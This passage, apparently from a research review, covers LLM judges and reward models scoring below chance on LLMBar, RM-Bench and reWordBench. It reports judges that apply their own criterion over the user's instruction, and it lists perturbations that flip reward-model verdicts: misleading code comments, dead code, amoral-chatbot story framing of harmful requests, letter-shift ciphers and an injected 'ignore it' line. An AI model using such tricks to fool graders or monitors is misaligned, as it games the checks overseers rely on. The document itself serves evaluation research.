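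Further evidence comes from a smaller set in the same study, for which Zeng and colleagues report no filtering by ChatGPT. Each instruction adds a strict requirement about wording and states that meeting it matters more than quality. A weak model's answer happens to meet the requirement, and a better-written answer doesn't. With rules in the prompt, PaLM 2 scored 19.1 per cent, LLaMA-2-70B 21.3 and ChatGPT 28.1. Even GPT-4 reached only 46.6. So judges can score below chance on this kind of pair even when nobody has selected the pairs by the judges' mistakes. This is probably because a judge that can't check the requirement chooses by quality instead, and the better-written answer is always wrong here.

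The filter still limits what we can conclude from the main result. Suppose that ChatGPT and a second judge each get 80 per cent of the unfiltered candidates right, and that the second judge also makes 80 per cent of ChatGPT's mistakes. The second judge will then score only 20 per cent on the pairs that ChatGPT gets wrong, so a judge that did well on the candidates can score far below chance after filtering. The result does show that LLaMA-2-70B usually prefers the wrong answer on pairs that pass the filter, and that it shares many of ChatGPT's mistakes. To find out whether it usually prefers polished answers that follow a neighbouring instruction, or how common such mistakes are, we would need its scores on the candidates that the researchers dropped.

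Phang and colleagues also found that their filter tended to keep questions on which people disagreed about the answer. This is less of a worry for LLMBar, because Zeng and colleagues checked every pair by hand after filtering, and the 95 per cent agreement suggests that few labels are doubtful.

### Changing the prompt

Zeng and colleagues tried several prompts, and three additions helped GPT-4. The first was a short list of rules telling the judge to prioritize following the instruction over helpfulness and detail, and to mark down answers that contain more or less than the user asked for. The second had the judge write up to three questions about what a good answer to the instruction must do, before it saw the answers. The third had the judge answer the instruction itself and use its own answer as a reference.

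| Prompt | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.1% | 32.0% | 32.6% |
| Rules | 80.8% | 30.6% | 37.1% |
| Rules and self-written questions | 82.0% | 37.3% | 38.3% |
| Rules and self-written reference | 82.6% | 31.7% | 41.5% |
| All three | 82.8% | 38.9% | 43.4% |

*Accuracy on adversarial pairs, averaged over the four subsets. Source: Zeng and colleagues.*

The rules alone accounted for nearly eight of the ten points GPT-4 gained. Apparently it could already check the instruction but hadn't given it enough weight. With all three additions, LLaMA-2-70B gained slightly more than GPT-4 and ChatGPT gained less, but both stayed below 50 per cent. The share of pairs ChatGPT got wrong in both orders fell from about 45 to 36 per cent, but only half of that drop was matched by a rise in correct verdicts. The other half was matched by a rise in verdicts that changed with the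 order of the answers. A self-written reference hardly helped ChatGPT, perhaps because its answers weren't reliable enough. A reference from a better model can help more. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter judge that scores answers one at a time, rose from 47.7 to 59.7 per cent with a reference written by GPT-4.

Making a judge more consistent did not make it more accurate. In one method, the judge compared each pair in both orders and, if its verdicts conflicted, reviewed its two explanations and made a final choice. This raised the share of adversarial pairs on which ChatGPT gave the same verdict in both orders to 80.1 per cent, from 61.3 per cent with rules alone, but it was right on only 33.3 per cent. Showing the judges one or two solved examples also made no real difference.

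A newer version of the written questions helps some models. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested "decision models", which return a probability for a fixed question without writing any text. One, Clef, scored 64.0 per cent on all of LLMBar when it compared the two answers directly, and 81.1 per cent when it answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each answer separately. The strongest decision models, which already scored about 87 per cent or more, gained nothing on LLMBar from the checklist.

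### Why step-by-step reasoning hurt in 2023

Asking GPT-4 to explain its verdict before giving it lowered its adversarial accuracy from 80.8 to 76.6 per cent, with the rules in place both times. Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations were often even more biased towards the more polished answer. GPT-4's results fit this account only weakly, because the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose only from about 15 to 17 per cent.

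PaLM 2's results do not fit the explanation that reasoning strengthens a preference for polish. Its accuracy fell much further with reasoning, from 65.2 to 55.1 per cent, but it was wrong in both orders on fewer pairs (about 15 per cent, down from 21). Its verdict depended on the order of the answers on 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 28 per cent without reasoning, so explaining the verdict seems to have made its choice less stable. ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-70B gained two or three points from reasoning, though they were still far below chance.

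Later work on other test sets suggests that step-by-step reasoning does not generally hurt pairwise judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that it often hurt judges that gave scores but helped in pairwise ranking, except when GPT-4o judged RewardBench.

### Judges trained to reason

The explanations in 2023 were brief, and the judges wrote them only because the prompt asked for them. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared small Qwen 3 models with this reasoning switched on and off. One of their tests was RewardBench's Chat Hard section, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, and they showed the models each pair in both orders.

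| Qwen 3 judge | Reasoning off | Off, with a reference answer | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 44.5% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 46.6% | 49.6% | 60.1% |
| 4 billion | 60.1% | 70.3% | 78.8% |

*Accuracy on Chat Hard. A stronger model wrote the reference answers. Source: Jayarao and colleagues.*

Reasoning took the 1.7-billion-parameter model from below 50 per cent to well above it, and helped the largest model even more. It did almost nothing for the smallest, so a model apparently needs some minimum ability to benefit from reasoning. Reasoning also took much less computation than putting solved examples in the prompt. For the largest model, seven examples raised accuracy to 69.4 per cent with about seven times the original computation, while reasoning raised it to 78.8 per cent with about twice the original. Using a reference answer took slightly less computation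 than reasoning but helped less.

Judges that reason also do better on coding tasks. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Qwen3-8B with reasoning beat Self-Taught 70B, a much larger model trained for judging, and judges without reasoning scored below 60 per cent.

In Subramanian's more recent tests on all 419 LLMBar pairs, Qwen3.5-4B scored 67.3 per cent without reasoning and 84.7 with it, although the second figure comes from only one order of the answers. GPT-5.6 scored 87.8 without reasoning and 89.6 with it, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.4 with reasoning. A strong model can therefore now score above chance without reasoning.

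These scores include the 100 natural pairs, so they are not directly comparable with the adversarial scores from 2023. Opus 5.5 must have got at least about 89 per cent of the adversarial pairs right. That is its adversarial score if it got every natural pair right, and the score is higher if it missed any natural pairs. The same calculation gives at least 57 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning, so even that small model did not score below chance on the adversarial pairs as a whole.

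The weakest judges do even worse on the adversarial pairs than their combined scores show. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3 per cent on the full set. If it got 75 of the natural pairs right, as the judges of 2023 typically did, it got only about 37 per cent of the adversarial pairs right. In the same study, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 67.8 per cent and GLM-5.1, a larger model from another family, scored 90.0 per cent.

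Training a judge specifically for the task does not guarantee a high score. *VERA* (2026) presents a method that keeps updating a judge during training. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter judge scored 65.0 per cent on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, and a 14-billion-parameter judge scored 70.2 per cent. Both scores are clearly above chance, but GPT-4 did slightly better in 2023 with a plain prompt.

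### How often this happens in ordinary comparisons

Zeng and colleagues chose their adversarial pairs to be misleading, so scores on them are a poor guide to how well a judge does on ordinary pairs. Even the judges that did worst on the adversarial pairs scored well above chance on the natural ones. They also scored well above chance on MT-Bench and two other ordinary test sets, where strong and weak judges got similar scores. We would expect this if weak judges rely on appearance and pairs in which the worse answer looks better are uncommon.

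Han and Kim tested five judges on real user requests. They ranked nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts and compared each ranking with one based on human votes, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A judge that usually preferred the worse system would have a negative correlation. All five correlations were positive, ranging from 0.17 to 0.89, but the median was 0.67, below the preregistered prediction of more than 0.8.

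Han and Kim then asked whether random errors could have produced these rankings. They simulated judges that tied and agreed with voters as often as the real ones did, but placed the disagreements at random. All five real correlations fell within the simulated range. They note that this doesn't show the errors were random, because nine systems are too few for the test to distinguish random errors from non-random ones. Other results show that the errors weren't entirely random. For instance, GPT-6 Luna gave Anthropic's systems an average score 0.245 higher than voters did, on a scale where a win counts as one.

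The votes are also a poor check for the preference for polished wrong answers found on LLMBar. If voters share that preference, they will agree with the judge on those answers, and the judge will look accurate. Detecting the problem requires labels based on correctness.

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had 10 to 27 models write free-text answers to each of five benchmarks with known answers. They then ranked the models by pairwise verdicts from gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight judge that never saw the correct answers. On four of the benchmarks, this ranking closely matched the ranking by accuracy, with a Spearman correlation (a measure of agreement between rankings) above 0.9 and only 6 to 9 per cent of model pairs in the wrong order. On the fifth, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, 20 per cent of pairs were in the wrong order. That is still a good result, because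 the judge could answer only 4.9 per cent of those questions itself.

The judge may still have been influenced by appearance. In about 58 per cent of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so it had to rely on other cues. One was "echo", in which a model keeps repeating itself after its final answer. Remeli and Hardt added echo to some answers and had another judge, OpenAI's o3, compare them. Adding echo to the first answer cut its chance of winning from 65 to 29 per cent when both answers were right or both were wrong, but had no clear effect when only one was right.

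In these benchmarks, models that echoed also tended to be less accurate, so following the cue usually helped the judge rank them correctly. Correcting for length and formatting hardly changed the rankings either, which suggests that cases where style and correctness conflicted were too rare, or too evenly spread across models, to matter much. LLMBar reverses the usual relationship between cue and accuracy by pairing a plain right answer with a polished wrong one.

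A judge can produce good rankings even if it usually picks the wrong answer on a small share of pairs, because each ranking averages thousands of verdicts. Remeli and Hardt also did not test models trained to win the comparisons. Such training could make conflict pairs more common, since it rewards a model for any feature that leads the judge to pick its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

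## Judges that apply a different criterion from the one they were given

A judge that picks the wrong answer on LLMBar may be unable to tell which answer follows the instruction, or it may be applying a different standard. In an appendix to the same study, Zeng and colleagues separated these possibilities by testing judges on the same pairs under two opposite instructions. LLaMA-2-70B was right in 99.2 per cent of its verdicts when the user wanted a helpful answer, but in only 5.9 per cent when the user wanted an unhelpful one. It could tell the answers apart, but it kept choosing the helpful one under both instructions.

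### The same answers under opposite instructions

The researchers took ordinary instructions with good answers and had GPT-4 write a second, unhelpful answer to each. They then added a prefix to each instruction asking for an unhelpful response. Pairs with the prefix form a set called Negation, in which the unhelpful answer is correct, and pairs without it form a set called Normal, in which the helpful answer is correct. The published percentages are consistent with 59 pairs, each judged in both orders.

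The prompt in these tests included the rules described earlier, which put carrying out the instruction ahead of helpfulness. A judge that picks the helpful answer on Negation therefore goes against both its own prompt and the user's request.

| Judge | Normal | Negation | Negation pairs wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 97.5% | 0 of 59 |
| PaLM 2 | 98.3% | 80.5% | 7 |
| ChatGPT | 99.2% | 20.3% | 38 |
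| Falcon-180B | 97.5% | 9.3% | 50 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 99.2% | 5.9% | 52 |

*Accuracy averaged over both orders, from Zeng and colleagues. The last column is calculated from their accuracy and consistency figures.*

LLaMA-2-70B chose the helpful answer in 99.2 per cent of verdicts without the prefix requesting an unhelpful answer and 94.1 per cent with it, a net difference of only five points. For GPT-4, the prefix cut the figure from 100 per cent to 2.5. A judge that ignored the prefix entirely would give the same verdicts on both sets, so its two scores would add up to 100. LLaMA-2-70B's add up to 105 and Falcon's to 107. A judge that guessed at random would also average a total of 100, but it would score about 50 on each set.

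Some judges' written reasoning also suggests that they applied a different criterion. A version of ChatGPT from March 2023, older than the one in the table, scored 84.7 per cent on Negation when it gave only a verdict and 29.7 per cent when it wrote an explanation first. Its score on Normal hardly changed. Zeng and colleagues found that its explanations often left out the prefix and then argued, accurately, that the helpful answer was more helpful. PaLM 2's score on Negation also fell when it explained its verdict first, to 51.7 per cent. Much of that drop came from instability, since it gave the same verdict in both orders on only 37 per cent of pairs.

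The researchers filtered the Negation pairs to keep those on which ChatGPT tended to choose the helpful answer despite the prefix. This lowers ChatGPT's score and probably affects the others. The unhelpful answer in these pairs is probably easy to recognise, which would also raise scores on Normal. GPT-4 wrote the unhelpful answers in GPTOut in the same way, but the filter there kept the ones that misled ChatGPT, and LLaMA-2-70B scored only about 55 per cent. Its 99.2 on Normal therefore doesn't mean that it can always recognise an unhelpful answer.

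Still, LLaMA-2-70B and Falcon were not used in the filtering, and they scored lower than ChatGPT. They may share some of its tendencies, but GPT-4's score shows that a judge could follow the instruction on these pairs.

### Adding in base 9

In another test, the instruction asks for a sum in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. One of the sums is 75 + 48:

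1. In the right-hand column, 5 + 8 makes thirteen, which is one nine and four. Write 4 and carry 1.
2. In the next column, 7 + 4 + 1 makes twelve, which is one nine and three. Write 13.
3. The answer is 134.

In base 9, 75 + 48 = 134, which in base 10 is 68 + 44 = 112. The wrong answer in the pair is 123, which comes from adding in base 10, although each step is described as base 9 arithmetic. A judge can catch the error by checking a single column.

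GPT-4 scored 21.3 per cent. The figures are consistent with a set of 54 pairs, of which it got 4 right in both orders and 35 wrong in both. The weaker judges scored between 50 and 56 per cent only because they nearly always picked the same position, and ChatGPT did so on every pair.

GPT-4 chose the base-10 working in 79 per cent of verdicts when the instruction asked for base 9, but in only 64 per cent when it asked for base 10. The instruction moved its choice in the wrong direction, so GPT-4 was not simply ignoring the base. It may have favoured the base-10 working because that working falsely claimed to be in base 9, the base the user asked for.

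Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score by less than a point. When the prompt included questions and a reference answer that GPT-4 had written itself, as in the earlier LLMBar tests, it scored 93.5 per cent and was right in both orders on 49 of the 54 pairs. The questions had to be about the particular instruction, not general standards. Nobody retrained the model, so GPT-4 must already have been able to apply the base-9 standard, and the extra steps got it to do so when comparing the answers.

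Zeng and colleagues did not try the questions and the reference separately on this set, so we don't know which helped more. A correct reference would settle most pairs, because only one answer would match it. But the researchers deliberately picked sums that GPT-4 got wrong with zero, one, two or four worked examples and got right with sixteen. This probably made the pairs unusually hard for GPT-4 to judge, and it also makes a correct reference less likely. If GPT-4 repeated its mistakes in the reference, much of the improvement must have come from the questions.

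The same additions raised ChatGPT's score on Negation from 20.3 to 69.5 per cent. LLaMA-2-70B reached only 16.1 per cent, perhaps because its questions and reference answers also didn't take the prefix into account.

### A standard learned in training

A reward model usually gets no instruction about what to reward, and the standard it learns from its training data can be wrong for another task. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) showed this with two sets of human preferences. For the helpfulness set, paid workers asked a chatbot for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one, so the other answer counts as better.

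The researchers trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons, varying the mixture from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10 per cent. They report that models trained only on helpfulness scored "significantly worse than chance" on harmlessness, and vice versa.

If a user asks for help with a bank robbery, the more helpful answer is a plan and the more harmless one is a refusal. A model that has learned to reward helpfulness will choose the plan. That choice follows its training correctly but is an error on the harmlessness test, and many of the test's requests are like this.

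Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) repeated the comparison on the same Anthropic data and reported exact figures in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and tested them on RewardBench pairs, where chance is 50 per cent.

| The better answer | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
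|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Refuses an offensive request | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Refuses an unsafe request (XSTest) | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Answers a safe request (XSTest) | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

*Mean accuracy, from Tanwar and Atanasova. XSTest is a test for models that refuse too readily.*

The models trained on harmlessness scored 74.3 per cent on LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, against 23.5 for the models trained on helpfulness. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model harder to mislead. But the same models scored only 17.8 per cent on easy pairs of ordinary answers from AlpacaEval, where the helpfulness models scored 87.4. A model that preferred the less forthcoming answer would show the same pattern without checking the instruction, so the high Neighbor score may come from a wrong criterion that those pairs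 happen to reward.

Bai and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training on both kinds of preference, which worked better in larger models. When they gave the harmlessness examples ten times as much weight, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4 per cent in their smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5 per cent in their largest (52 billion). But Tanwar and Atanasova's small models trained on both kinds still scored below chance on dangerous requests.

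They traced part of the difficulty to neurons that matter for both objectives. They copied these neurons' activations into a mixed model, first from a helpfulness model and then from a harmlessness model. The two changes tended to move the mixed model's accuracy on harmlessness tasks in opposite directions, but had almost no effect on its accuracy on helpfulness tasks.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety model's score if the request carried a risk tag or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness model's score otherwise. That threshold caught only 55 per cent of the unsafe answers in Meta's test set, so the system depended heavily on the tags. In Meta's tests, SteamSHP, which also did badly on LLMBar, scored 66.8 per cent on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 34.2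 per cent on its harmlessness pairs.

### Recent tests with reversed or unusual criteria

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested a newer judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote the grading criteria. The judge passed or failed one answer at a time. Another model rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, while the conversation and the answer stayed the same. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8 per cent of answers by the model Gemma and 32.2 per cent of those by Llama.

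Qwen2.5-7B's errors differ from LLaMA-2-70B's on Negation, although the behaviour looks similar. Qwen2.5-7B failed 82.4 per cent of Gemma's answers under both the original criterion and its opposite, so its main problem was a bias towards failing answers. Some of these double failures may be correct, since an answer that never mentions a dose fails both "gives the right dose" and "gives a wrong dose".

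In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had a model write one answer to satisfy it and one to violate it. The judge passed only the satisfying answer in 186 of 493 pairs and only the violating answer in 88. It gave both the same verdict in the rest. Counted as pairwise comparisons, with half credit for ties, these verdicts are about 60 per cent accurate, which is poor but above chance.

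Judges respond to the criteria they receive. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found that the content of the criteria affects a judge's strictness more than the choice of judge model does. But a judge that responds to what a criterion mentions can still apply the criterion wrongly when it is reversed.

Reward models can also learn to apply a stated criterion. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, note that a customer-service bot may need short answers and a research assistant detailed ones, so the same two answers can deserve opposite verdicts. They built a test with 50 stated principles and 1,002 rankings of answers, and found that existing reward models adapted poorly to new principles. They then trained a reward model that reads the principle along with the answers, and it adapted better. The labels came from four language models, and they kept only those that two people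 accepted. A preference shared by all four models could still have influenced them.

PrincipleBench, from *RLBFF* (2025), uses human annotations instead. In each of its 487 pairs, one answer meets a principle, such as avoiding repetition, and the other doesn't. But meeting most of these principles makes any answer better, so a judge that ignored the principle and chose the better answer overall would often be right. Reversed criteria are a harder test because the answer that is better overall is then the wrong choice. A later section describes some vision-language judges that also ignore the criterion named in the prompt.

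### Finding the cause of a low score

A judge that disregards its instruction, one that has learned a conflicting value, and a good judge whose results contain a clerical error can all get the same low score. The person preparing the data may swap the labels, a program may treat 1 as the best score when it is the worst, or the code that reads the verdicts may exchange A and B. This kind of mistake is easy to make with Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data, where treating the workers' choices as the preferred answers will train a model to favour harm. A bug that reverses the sign of a reward has the same effect, and a later section covers a case.

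A clerical error that reverses A and B affects every pair, so easy, ordinary pairs will usually reveal it. A judge that should score 95 per cent on them will score 5. LLaMA-2-70B scored 99.2 per cent on Normal, so its A and B verdicts were not swapped there.

A partial reversal is harder to spot. When a researcher swaps the two answers, the program has to convert the second verdict back to the original order. If it doesn't, a judge that is always right will appear to score 100 per cent in one order and zero in the other. It will average 50 per cent and seem to contradict itself on every pair, like a judge that always picks the same position. Reading a few raw verdicts next to the answers should reveal the error.

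If the data and code are sound, the next thing to try is a more explicit prompt. GPT-4's recovery on the base-9 sums shows that it had the ability but wasn't using it. A reward model that receives no criterion can't improve this way, and needs different training data or a second model for the other standard. When a prompted judge doesn't improve, as with LLaMA-2-70B on Negation, it may be too weak to follow the instruction, or its training may have given it a preference for helpful answers too strong for a prompt to override.

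### When the label is at fault

Sometimes the judge disagrees with a label because the label is wrong. One way to check is to give the judge's exact instructions to people who haven't seen the labels. If they mostly agree with the judge, either the label needs correcting or the instructions don't describe what the test is meant to measure.

In one LLMBar pair, the user asks for a nickname. The first answer asks for an interesting fact about the user, and the second offers the nickname "Nickname". The first answer is labelled as better, because hardly anyone would accept "Nickname" as a nickname. But the rules in the judge's prompt put carrying out the instruction first, and the second answer does that, if only literally, so a judge that picks it has not clearly made a mistake.

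A few doubtful labels like this won't push a score below 50 per cent. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63 per cent of a sample of comparisons, but random disagreements could not make a good judge score below chance either. The labels would have to be wrong in a consistent direction, which can happen when the labellers used a different standard from the judge's. Bai and colleagues report that their workers often preferred answers containing broken web links, because nobody expected them to check facts carefully. On those pairs, a judge that correctly penalised the broken links would disagree with the labels.

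Anthropic's researchers wrote two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. In the one they labelled better, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other explains the process in detail but gives the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward models strongly preferred the detailed answer. The label is right if honesty matters more than apparent helpfulness, but the workers whose choices trained these models might well have preferred the detailed answer too.

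## Reward models that follow style and wording on RM-Bench and reWordBench

Presentation can mislead many reward models, like those that preferred the detailed answer with the wrong number of electors. On RM-Bench, a test set from 2024, 26 of 36 reward models scored below 50 per cent when the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. The best reward models now get about 90 per cent of the same comparisons right. On reWordBench, from 2025, misleading comments in program code pushed eight of ten models below 50 per cent.

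### How training on pairs can reward length

Developers train a reward model by reducing its loss, which for one pair is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chosen answer:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Here r is again the score. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. The data don't record why an answer was chosen, so the model can reduce its loss by using any property that helps predict which answer was chosen.

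Suppose that the longer answer wins a share p of the pairs, and that the model has no other way to tell the answers apart. If it gives the longer answer a bonus of b points, its average loss is

−p log σ(b) − (1 − p) log σ(−b)

This is lowest when σ(b) = p, or b = log(p / (1 − p)). If the longer answer wins 60 per cent of the time, the best bonus is 0.41 points, which correctly represents 60 per cent confidence. But the verdict depends only on which score is higher, so the model always picks the longer answer when it can't tell which is better.

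Real preference data have about this much imbalance. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts from open datasets in which the longer answer won 56 to 63 per cent of the time. Some of those wins were probably deserved, since a longer answer can be more complete, but the training loss doesn't distinguish them from undeserved ones.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a reward model scoring a wrong answer above a correct one. The model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave 4.48 points to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the explanation wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

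### How RM-Bench separates style from correctness

RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o respond to each question several times, then used known answers or automatic tests to pick one correct and one incorrect response. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert a factual error into a correct response, and people checked both versions. In the safety pairs, the better response either refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one that sounds alarming.

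The errors can be small. One coding task asks for the nearest whole number, with halves rounded away from zero. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14 instead of 15.

Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. GPT-4o produced the plainer versions by removing the formatting and then summarising. Every correct version meets every incorrect one, which gives nine comparisons for each question:

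| | Wrong answer is short | Wrong answer is detailed | Wrong answer is detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer is short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer is detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer is detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The Hard comparisons are all conflict pairs, and the wrong answer can be much longer than the correct one. In chat, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the formatted wrong ones average 489.

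### What the 46.6 per cent figure measures

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the best overall score, has a Hard score of 46.6 per cent, averaged over the four subject areas. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues present this one model's score as the average for leading models under interference from style. The mean Hard score of all 36 models in their detailed results is slightly lower, at 43.9 per cent.

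The average also hides how badly the Skywork model did outside safety:

| Subject | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Mathematics | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Safety | 97.7% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| Average | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |

*Accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from Liu and colleagues. The safety row is the mean of the two kinds of safety request.*

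On the Hard comparisons in chat, mathematics and code, the model averaged only 31 per cent accuracy. Over hundreds of questions, that is too far below 50 per cent to be due to luck. The model did well on safety, probably because a refusal and a helpful answer are easy to tell apart whatever their style.

In the formula from the first section, a judge follows a surface feature with probability f and otherwise judges content with accuracy c. It should then score f + (1 − f)c on Easy and (1 − f)c on Hard, so the gap between the two scores estimates f. Liu and colleagues tested several 13-billion-parameter reward models from the same series, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset, and the gap varies a great deal:

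| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap between Easy and Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 69.2% | 61.4% | 49.7% | 19.5 points |
| StackExchange | 86.7% | 60.3% | 23.7% | 63.0 points |
| Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 71.5 points |

*Accuracy from Liu and colleagues. The gap is calculated from their figures.*

By this estimate, the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes followed style about 72 per cent of the time. The formula then implies that c is 54.4 per cent, close to the model's 54.2 per cent score on Normal, where the styles match. The model had learned almost nothing about correctness, so its choices depended mostly on style. The voters may have rewarded style, or their votes may have been too noisy for the model to learn much about correctness.

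The estimate fails when a model's bias differs between subjects. A fourth model in the series, trained on a dataset called Nectar, had an average gap of only 16 points because two opposite biases partly cancelled. In chat it strongly favoured the richer style, scoring 74.5 per cent on Easy and 15.9 on Hard. In mathematics it favoured the plainer style, scoring 32.1 per cent on Easy and 63.6 on Hard.

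A high Hard score can also come from a preference for plain answers. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model, scored 69.4 per cent on Hard, one of the best results, but only 57.5 per cent on Easy. A reward model that judged content alone would score about the same on Easy, Normal and Hard.

### Current scores on RM-Bench

Newer reward models do much better, although size alone has not helped much. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B led RewardBench in December 2025, yet it scored only 52.4 per cent on Hard in tests reported in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026). Models that write out their reasoning before judging score higher. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists RM-R1, with 32 billion parameters, at 70.4 per cent and BR-RM, with 8 billion, at 76.1 per cent.

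The largest improvement came from better training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million and trained models of several sizes on them. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports a Hard score of 86.5 per cent for the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B, which is also the base of the Skywork model that scored 46.6 per cent.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
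|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same, trained on the 40-million-pair set | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

*Sources, from top to bottom: Liu and colleagues, *Skywork-Reward-V2* for the two Qwen3 models, *Open Rubric System*, and Wang and colleagues.*

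Even the 0.6-billion-parameter version scores above 50 per cent on average, though it may score below that in some subjects. Small differences in scores between papers mean little, because the same model can score differently in each. FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored 43.3 per cent on Hard in Liu and colleagues' tests and 49.8 per cent in Shinoda and colleagues'.

RM-Bench's Hard score also covers only biases toward length and formatting, so a reward model that scores well can still have others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and found persistent biases such as sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular models.

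### Small changes that reverse the verdict

RM-Bench varies style on purpose, but a reward model can also depend on accidental details of a test set. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) describes one such detail in the mathematics pairs of RewardBench. The correct answer always has its result in a LaTeX box and the wrong answer always has it under the heading "# Answer", so a model could score 100 per cent on these pairs by looking for the box.

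Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and the accuracy of a later version of the Skywork 8B model fell from about 95 to 73 per cent. The box always accompanies the right answer in the original pairs and the wrong one after the swap, so the drop suggests that the model followed the format on about 22 per cent of pairs and judged the rest by something else. None of the ten models tested fell below 50 per cent, and InternLM2-20B barely changed, scoring 94 per cent before the swap and 95 after.

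The swap is one of 28 changes in reWordBench. Some should preserve the meaning of the text, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors or putting quotation marks around it. Others add misleading material but don't change which answer is better. Wu and colleagues applied them to seven reward models and three judges that compare two answers directly. At least seven of the changes pushed one or more models below 50 per cent:

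| Change | Models below 50% | Largest fall among them |
|---|---|---|
| Mark each line of correct code "# bad" and each line of wrong code "# good" | 8 of 10 | 96% to 10% (GRM-Llama3.2-3B) |
| Add the other answer's code at the end, where it never runs | 7 | 93% to 15% (Skywork 8B) |
| Put a harmful request inside a story about an amoral computer | 3 | 91% to 12% (Self-taught-evaluator 70B) |
| Put a harmful request inside a story about an amoral chatbot | 2 | 91% to 8% (Self-taught-evaluator 70B) |
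| Shift each letter of the request by 2 places | 1 | 92% to 19% (GRM-Llama3-8B) |
| Shift each letter of the request by 13 places | 1 | 92% to 28% (GRM-Llama3-8B) |
| Paste the better answer above the request and say to ignore it | 1 | 87% to 44% (URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B) |

*Compiled from the detailed results in Wu and colleagues.*

The comments had the widest effect, although they don't change what the code does. When Wu and colleagues marked both answers "# bad", nine of the ten models still scored at least 88 per cent, so comments alone did little harm to those models. But when the labels "good" and "bad" conflicted with the code, most of them followed the labels, and only InternLM2-20B (56 per cent) and Self-taught-evaluator (63 per cent) stayed above 50 per cent.

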